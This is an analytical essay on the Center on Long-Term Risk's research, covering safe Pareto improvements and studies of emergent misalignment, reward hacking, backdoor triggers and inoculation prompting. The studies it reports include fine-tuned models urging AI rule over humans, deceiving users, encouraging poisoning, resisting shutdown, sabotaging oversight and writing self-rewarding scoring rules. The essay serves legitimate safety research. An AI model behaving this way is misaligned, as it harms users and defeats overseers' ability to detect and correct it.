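The idea of surrogate goals has spread beyond the people who invented it. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), a technical paper on safe Pareto improvements, cites both Baumann's article and Clifton's agenda. A PhD fellowship on existential risk from AI, funded by the Future of Life Institute, paid for Oesterheld's work on the paper, so existential-risk money supported an idea that began in s-risk research. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) continues this work.

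In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2024) propose a game theory of highly advanced AI agents. They argue that AI systems will interact more often and with more at stake, and that they differ from the agents game theorists usually study. This argument doesn't depend on any view about suffering. Because Oesterheld co-wrote the paper, it is only weak evidence that the field would have developed the same way without s-risk researchers. But Tennenholtz's program and the training experiments that Clifton cites show that much of the groundwork came from elsewhere.

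The Cooperative AI Foundation supports a much broader programme. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the paper that inspired it, lists driving on motorways, scheduling meetings, trade, peace and preparing for pandemics among the problems of cooperation that AI research could help people solve. Few of these involve extortion, and s-risks are at most a small part of the subject.

The foundation nevertheless has close links with s-risk researchers. Clifton and Oesterheld co-wrote its first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), with 42 others. The foundation has also given CLR a grant for experiments on what makes AI systems spiteful. In March 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026) featured a talk on safe Pareto improvements by Nathaniel Sauerberg, a doctoral student and former CLR summer fellow. He still helped with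 CLR's research after his fellowship, mentoring one of its new fellows on the same topic that summer, as the Center on Long-Term Risk reported.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has also adapted its language to a wider audience. Its *Research overview* includes a 2021 article that presents failed bargaining between AI systems as "a unique existential risk". In the same year, Allan Dafoe, whose governance agenda overlaps with Clifton's, co-wrote a CLR workshop paper on AI systems that disagree about what is fair. The existential-risk label is accurate, because a war between AI systems could kill everyone. But readers who know only that label may conclude that any settlement that avoids extinction is good enough, and so overlook the threats that worried Baumann.

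### Asking AI companies to keep an option open

In its 2026 agenda, CLR tries to turn the theory into requests that AI companies could grant with little effort. DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but isn't certain they will. An early system, or the people supervising it, might make a hasty commitment that permanently rules out these improvements. If 80 per cent of future systems would use them anyway and CLR's advice raised this to 82 per cent, the advice would remove a tenth of the remaining risk. That would be worthwhile if the conflicts are as terrible as CLR fears and the advice has no serious side effects.

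In one of DiGiovanni's examples, a developer takes the sensible precaution of forbidding its AI to change its own values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone, no human could approve a surrogate goal, and the surviving AI would have to fight on without one. DiGiovanni would allow an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. Alignment researchers may be harder to convince, because the AI would have to judge when the exception applied, and a misaligned system might judge dishonestly.

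CLR is also designing tests of whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, fail to suggest a safe Pareto improvement where one is clearly advisable, or misunderstand the concept even after reading an explanation. DiGiovanni plans to start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents. He admits that clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of cases, and that it is unclear how well evidence from current models will apply to later ones. But safety teams at AI companies know how to use test results, even though few of their staff are familiar with this branch of game theory.

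CLR is preparing a written pitch for those staff, with historical precedents such as single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies. One of the requests easiest to meet would be to include good explanations of safe Pareto improvements in training data. CLR also hopes to have AI research assistants do some of the theoretical work, though DiGiovanni has found current models mostly poor at it.

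DiGiovanni credits Christiano and others with significant input on the agenda, though he says their help doesn't imply that they endorse the whole strategy. EAF had hoped to gain this kind of intellectual exchange from closer ties with alignment researchers.

### Why some of the work stays private

CLR lists 140 research outputs on its website but keeps much of its work on conflict unpublished, including most of its research on when to intervene against s-risks. Clifton gave one reason in 2020, which was that a better understanding of credible commitment might make threats more effective and more common. He added that naive use of idealised models may do more harm than good, as some critics believe happened in Cold War strategy.

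CLR has since found that trying to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them. For example, an AI might bargain harder because it expects less harm if bargaining fails. DiGiovanni also plans to keep CLR's benchmark for AI research assistants internal by default, since companies could use it to train models that are better at abstract reasoning in general.

An independent organisation would have the same reasons for secrecy. But outsiders cannot check unpublished arguments, and a company might reasonably hesitate to change how it trains its models based on reasoning it has seen only in part. CLR partly addresses this by showing drafts to people it trusts and asking for their objections. Many of the people best able to find mistakes work in AI safety or academic game theory, so CLR's connection to these larger fields gives it critics it would otherwise have trouble finding.

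## Model personas: s-risk researchers in mainstream AI safety

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) publishes its experiments on language models more freely than its work on conflict. The experiments are one of CLR's two streams of research, according to its *Updates*, and they study model personas. CLR chose this subject partly because outsiders could follow and judge the results. Its researchers have since written papers with well-known AI safety researchers, and OpenAI has built on one of those papers.

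### Why malice is worse than indifference

Earlier experiments at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) measured traits that might lead a powerful AI to create suffering on purpose, especially during a conflict. CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda* shifts the focus to how these traits arise and how training could prevent them. It also adds motives that can arise without conflict, such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. Surrogate goals offer little protection against these motives.

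An AI that is indifferent to people might kill everyone because they are in its way, whereas a malicious one has a reason to keep its victims alive. Suppose a future AI has a 10 per cent chance of being indifferent and a 0.1 per cent chance of being malicious. Suppose also that either would end humanity's prospects, and that research could halve one of the two probabilities.

| | Indifferent AI | Malicious AI |
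|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 0.1% |
| Suffering if it happens | 10 units | 100,000 units |
| Fall in the risk of existential catastrophe if research halves the probability | 5 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |
| Fall in expected suffering if research halves the probability | 0.5 units | 50 units |

On these invented numbers, someone who wants to prevent existential catastrophe gains a hundred times as much from work on indifference, and someone who wants to prevent suffering gains a hundred times as much from work on malice. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research*, published in December 2025, claims that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both kinds of risk. It reduces both in the example too, but very unevenly. A researcher who cares only about extinction needs another reason to study malice, and the experiments provide one by showing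 that training can make a model malicious by accident.

CLR loosely defines a latent persona as a bundle of traits that tend to occur together in the text a model learns from. A model trained on millions of stories and arguments can imitate many kinds of people. Later training strengthens one character, the helpful assistant. If training rewards a single trait from a different character, the model may also take on that character's other, untrained traits. CLR thinks this could make personas useful where direct training fails. For example, training a model never to cheat is hard because it requires tests on which cheating is impossible.

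The approach may not carry over to the AI systems CLR worries about most. If a future AI is a perfectly rational maximiser, its goals and beliefs will fully determine what it does, whatever its "character". Heavy training by reward might also give every powerful system the same traits regardless of its starting persona, or produce a persona so alien that human psychology is no guide to it. CLR raises these objections itself and calls its research "a bit of a bet" that the first powerful systems will resemble today's. One reader replied that today's models are already less like neutral simulators that can play anyone, because training on long tasks gives them a central character of their own. CLR answers the general worry by saying it knows of nothing else to test today that is much more likely to apply to future systems. I would make this case less strongly for sadism, which nobody has shown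 to be a by-product of ordinary training, but the bet is reasonable for a small group.

### Malice from insecure code

The research began when Jan Betley, Owain Evans and six colleagues gave finished language models a little extra training, called fine-tuning, on examples of an assistant that answers requests for code with insecure programs and doesn't warn the user. The models unexpectedly became malicious in conversations unrelated to code. They said that AI should enslave humans, gave harmful advice and acted deceptively. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to the abstract in *Research*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of publications, the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, though even these models sometimes gave normal answers. In a later version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, the share of misaligned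 answers was up to 50 per cent.

When the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, the broad misalignment did not appear. The model had apparently learned from what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it. The fine-tuned models also behaved differently from "jailbroken" ones, which simply agree to harmful requests. When the training examples contained insecure code only after a trigger, the model was misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

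Two of the paper's eight authors, Niels Warncke and Daniel Tan, have worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), though Tan joined only after the paper came out in February 2025. CLR describes its part as a collaboration, which is fair, since the first and last authors, Betley and Evans, were not on its staff.

### Harmless cheating and unpopular taste

CLR had a larger part in the next study, *School of Reward Hacks*. Mia Taylor, then CLR's research director, was first author, with James Chua, Betley, Johannes Treutlein and Evans as co-authors. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task as intended. The team collected more than a thousand examples of reward hacking on short, low-stakes tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and fine-tuned four models on them.

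The models also cheated in new settings. They chose graders who knew less, and when asked to write their own scoring rule, they wrote one that gave them the highest score. GPT-4.1 went further, writing fantasies about becoming a dictator, encouraging users to poison their husbands and trying to avoid being shut down, although nothing in its training examples was harmful. Training on a control set of similar examples without the cheating had no such effect. Taylor and her colleagues called the evidence preliminary and wanted it confirmed with more realistic tasks and training.

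An earlier, more realistic test had a milder result. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, examined a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. The model scored zero on the paper's main measure of misalignment, but it was more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. CLR's summary, that emergent misalignment "can arise" from demonstrations of reward hacking, is therefore accurate, but a reader could easily think it covers more kinds of cheating than the experiments tested.

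Anders Woodruff, a CLR summer fellow whom Taylor mentored, asked whether training data had to contain misbehaviour to make a model misaligned. He had noticed that misaligned models tended to express unpopular tastes in art and music, whether they had been trained on medical disinformation, lies or reward hacks. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (2025), he trained GPT-4.1 on questions about taste with unpopular answers, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave misaligned answers to 15.9 per cent of the standard test questions. Training on popular tastes led to notably fewer misaligned answers, and a Qwen model showed the same pattern.

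Woodruff also varied how strongly the assistant expressed its preferences and how much it explained them. Mild, well-explained dislike of popular taste still caused misalignment. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the model learned to do harm from examples of harm, but leaves several others. One reader suggested that the model had learned to be contrary, and proposed testing this with "follow your passion", popular career advice that another model considered bad. A merely contrary model would reject the advice, while a malicious one would recommend it. Another reader wondered whether any low-quality data would cause emergent misalignment, and a day after the note appeared someone reported that it did.

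The judge in these tests may also mark an answer as misaligned when the model has only become careless. A commenter gave the example of a model that tells a user how to clear a jammed pistol but leaves out important precautions. Some of the 15.9 per cent could be bad advice of this kind.

### Asking for the behaviour you don't want

CLR's researchers then led work on a remedy. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a sentence to each training example telling the model to behave in the unwanted way (for example, to be evil), and leave that sentence out when people use the model. If the instruction already explains the bad behaviour, training is less likely to change the model's character.

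Their simplest experiment used school mathematics problems with correct answers, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally carries both habits over to unrelated questions after this training. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the opposite effect. In another experiment, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model later used Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and French about 40 per cent. When only the Spanish half carried the instruction, it reliably answered in French.

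The logic is easier to see with numbers. Training pushes a model hardest towards answers it finds improbable. A common measure of surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. If a model would give a Spanish answer with a probability of 1 per cent, the surprise is 4.6. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 60 per cent, the surprise falls to 0.5, and little pressure remains to make the model speak Spanish everywhere. (These probabilities are only an illustration.)

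For emergent misalignment, the instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Tan and his colleagues tested it when training models on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 100 times, had another model grade the answers, and repeated the training three times. The instruction almost eliminated the broad misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow task. An instruction that described the hidden coding errors also worked, but a very similar one that did not mention them had no such effect, so the instruction's meaning matters and not just its presence.

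The method also worked against a planted trigger. The researchers mixed 6,000 insecure examples containing a special marker with 6,000 secure examples without it. An inoculation prompt that mentioned only "an unusual token" stopped the marker from bringing out misaligned answers, so the defender did not need to know the marker or which examples were poisoned.

Six of the seven authors were affiliated with CLR. The seventh, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, gave extensive comments. Tan set the direction, ran most of the experiments and did most of the writing. Woodruff developed the experiment on taste and tested emergent misalignment in openly available models. Warncke studied how the habits develop during training. He also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and found that "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar association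 between Alice and capital letters worked less well. Maxime Riché helped with early experiments, and Arun Jose and Taylor contributed early ideas and feedback.

Inoculation does not remove the malicious persona. Tan and colleagues found that other system prompts (the instructions given to a model before a conversation) could bring the misalignment back fairly easily. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) confirms this for GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code, some of which gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts. An ordinary developer may accept a technique that makes malice rare, but it is less reassuring to someone concerned with s-risks, because one unlucky sentence can still call up the malicious persona. Yudkowsky wanted designers to keep their systems far from this kind of disaster.

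CLR's researchers spent part of 2026 working on these weaknesses. Riché and Warncke compared seven experimental set-ups and found that some apparent successes of inoculation came from a simpler effect, in which a model ties whatever it learns to the fixed wording of the training prompt. Varying the wording between examples restored the wanted habits, but also some of the unwanted ones. A later project with Riché applies inoculation only where it is needed and trains the model on known safe examples under ordinary prompts. A safe pool of 5 per cent, repeated until it made up a quarter of the training, reduced leakage to the level of clean data. Another paper replaces the inoculation sentence with a small add-on that carries the bad trait during training, after which developers discard it. The add-on did well across nine set-ups, but the results are too uncertain to show how much it improves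 on other methods.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and others added

In OpenAI's follow-up paper, Wang and colleagues credit Betley's team with the discovery, reproduce it, and ask why it happens. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers. Bad advice in any of these fields made the model broadly misaligned, but correct advice did not. A model trained to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

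They then compared the models' internal activity before and after training with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into separate features. From 2.1 million features they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and strengthened or weakened each one to see what it did. Ten strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, and OpenAI named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it in a misaligned model suppressed the malice. Several of the others related to sarcasm.

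This is good evidence for the persona explanation, because the researchers changed the feature and saw the behaviour change. They also found emergent misalignment in a reasoning model, o3-mini, which they had trained by rewarding wrong answers rather than by showing it examples. Its written reasoning sometimes referred to taking on a "bad boy persona".

Some of the results were encouraging. The toxic feature became more active even when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad and ordinary tests still found no misalignment, so it might serve as an early warning. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. After 35 steps of training on secure code, misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent, and training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent. OpenAI cautions that this applies to emergent misalignment, not to misaligned behaviour in general.

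Researchers elsewhere have traced the personas to before fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bonn studied four openly available models. By strengthening single features, they produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in previously well-behaved models. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning helps predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards. Both results fit CLR's view that fine-tuning brings out characters the model had already learned.

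CLR writes that concurrent and follow-up work by Anthropic found inoculation prompting effective against reward hacking and the emergent misalignment that results from it. The concurrent work is a 2025 paper by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, also called *Inoculation Prompting*. The team included members of Anthropic, its fellowship programme and Redwood Research. They tested inoculation on four problems: cheating on coding tasks, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, flattery in mathematics, and toxic replies on Reddit. It reduced the unwanted behaviour in each. Emergent misalignment was not among the four, so CLR's claim about it depends on Anthropic's later work.

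Wichers and colleagues also offer a practical rule that the better an instruction brings out the bad behaviour before training, the better it usually works as an inoculation. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.90 in the cases they could measure. But the method was sensitive to wording. An instruction to behave as though the user's answer were right became much less effective against flattery when the researchers replaced "behave" with "respond".

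### From winning to spite

The public knows least about the experiments most specific to s-risks. CLR wanted to know whether training a model on constant-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, makes it spiteful in other situations. A spiteful agent accepts a loss to make another agent worse off.

Such games are a plausible source of spite because spite and selfishness lead to the same behavior in them. In the invented example below, the first number in each option is the AI's points and the second is its opponent's.

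| | Options | A selfish AI chooses | A spiteful AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training game, always 10 points in total | 7 and 3, or 4 and 6 | 7 and 3 | 7 and 3 |
| Later situation, total can vary | 6 and 6, or 5 and 0 | 6 and 6 | 5 and 0 |

Selfishness and spite earn the same reward throughout training, so the reward doesn't determine which one the model learns. The two motives lead to different behaviour only later, when the spiteful AI gives up a point to take six from its opponent. Real training might still favour selfishness, because it is simpler or because it appears more often in the model's training text, but only an experiment can show which motive training favours.

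In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) considered how the goals a model represents early in training affect what it does later, then tested whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games leads to spite. The Foresight Institute and the Cooperative AI Foundation paid for this work. CLR described it as unpublished that December, and its list of research for 2026 includes no paper or post on the result. The experiment may have found nothing, may be unfinished, or may have a result that CLR prefers to keep private.

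The nearest published test comes from outside CLR. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its own score in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The model learned to betray its cooperative opponent, and its selfishness carried over to other tests, including one in which a player decides how to divide a sum of money. But the model became more concerned with its own payoff, which is closer to indifference than to spite.

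The studies of emergent misalignment don't settle the matter either. OpenAI's test has 44 questions. About five concern power, three concern opinions of humans, and most of the others are about health, dangerous activities, unethical advice and preferences. A model can do badly on them without giving up any other goal to hurt someone. The "toxic persona" talks like a comic-book villain, but nobody knows whether a more capable version would act like one over a long period when cruelty interfered with its other goals.

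### What the association brought

There is solid evidence that CLR gained skill and recognition. Tan and Warncke worked on the original study with more established AI safety researchers, and within eight months they and their CLR colleagues had written their own paper on how to prevent the effect. Papers with CLR authors have appeared at leading machine-learning conferences and in *Nature*. *Character training and persona steering*, part of an outside review of AI safety research, lists the paper on inoculation beside work by OpenAI and Anthropic. Much the same audience had engaged little with CLR's 2022 articles on conflict.

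The work also brought in money and advice. Open Philanthropy, the Foresight Institute and the Cooperative AI Foundation supported the inoculation paper. Its acknowledgements thank Evans, Betley, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who co-wrote the competing paper. Researchers outside the community would have found such advice harder to get.

The evidence that CLR's work has influenced AI companies is weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic have studied the same phenomena, and OpenAI advises developers to check their data carefully near the end of training. A change to a company's training because of CLR's work would be much better evidence, but in its review of 2025, CLR claims only interest and follow-up research. Even such a change might be hard to trace to CLR, since Anthropic's researchers had their own version of the technique.

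### How much would have happened anyway

Inoculation prompting would almost certainly exist without CLR. Both papers appeared in October 2025, and each presents the method as new. The two teams were in contact, so their work was not fully independent, but the Anthropic team had its own experiments and code. Earlier that year, Runjin Chen and colleagues, including Evans and an Anthropic researcher, described a related idea called preventative prompting. CLR's distinctive additions were the tests on emergent misalignment and planted triggers. Others might have run those tests a few months later, given how many groups were studying the subject.

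CLR also did not invent the idea of personas, which Anthropic traces to two authors writing in 2022. Some of the main work since then has involved nobody listed at CLR. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) maps the characters that several models can adopt and how these relate to the default assistant. Its authors came from Oxford, Anthropic and two training programmes, and included Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare.

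The original study is harder to judge. Its first and last authors worked elsewhere and would probably have kept studying how models generalise, but a surprising result can depend on which people are involved. The case that CLR made a difference is strongest for Woodruff's experiment, which came out of CLR's own fellowship and which Taylor supervised. It changed how emergent misalignment was understood by showing that the training data can look innocent. Even so, readers ran similar experiments so quickly that somebody else would probably have found this out before long.

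The part specific to suffering has stayed small. CLR lists nine outputs on model personas for 2026, and only the summary of the agenda mentions suffering. Three aim to improve or check inoculation. Others deal with models that hide deceptive reasoning, or whose own values quietly affect their advice. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 rated the AI bubble as less likely to burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic than when the user was considering OpenAI. This is useful safety research, but an s-risk organisation has no special reason to do it.

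A count of summaries may understate the connection. If malice spreads through personas, better ways of controlling personas should also help against sadism, even when the papers that develop them don't mention it. CLR also says that no single path to catastrophe stands out, which is a reason to prefer general findings. But the same argument would justify almost any research on how models generalise. It is more convincing when CLR or others apply the general methods to spite, for instance by testing whether inoculation prevents it.

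The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had earlier said in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that the value of work on preventing spite depends on whether the goals a system picks up early in training still shape it much later. If they do, developers might prevent spite even in an AI whose other goals they fail to control. CLR did not think it was the best group to investigate this and expected the findings to come from alignment researchers. That alone makes its association with them useful, but they are less likely to go on to look for spite, since they would count both a selfish AI and a spiteful one as failures.
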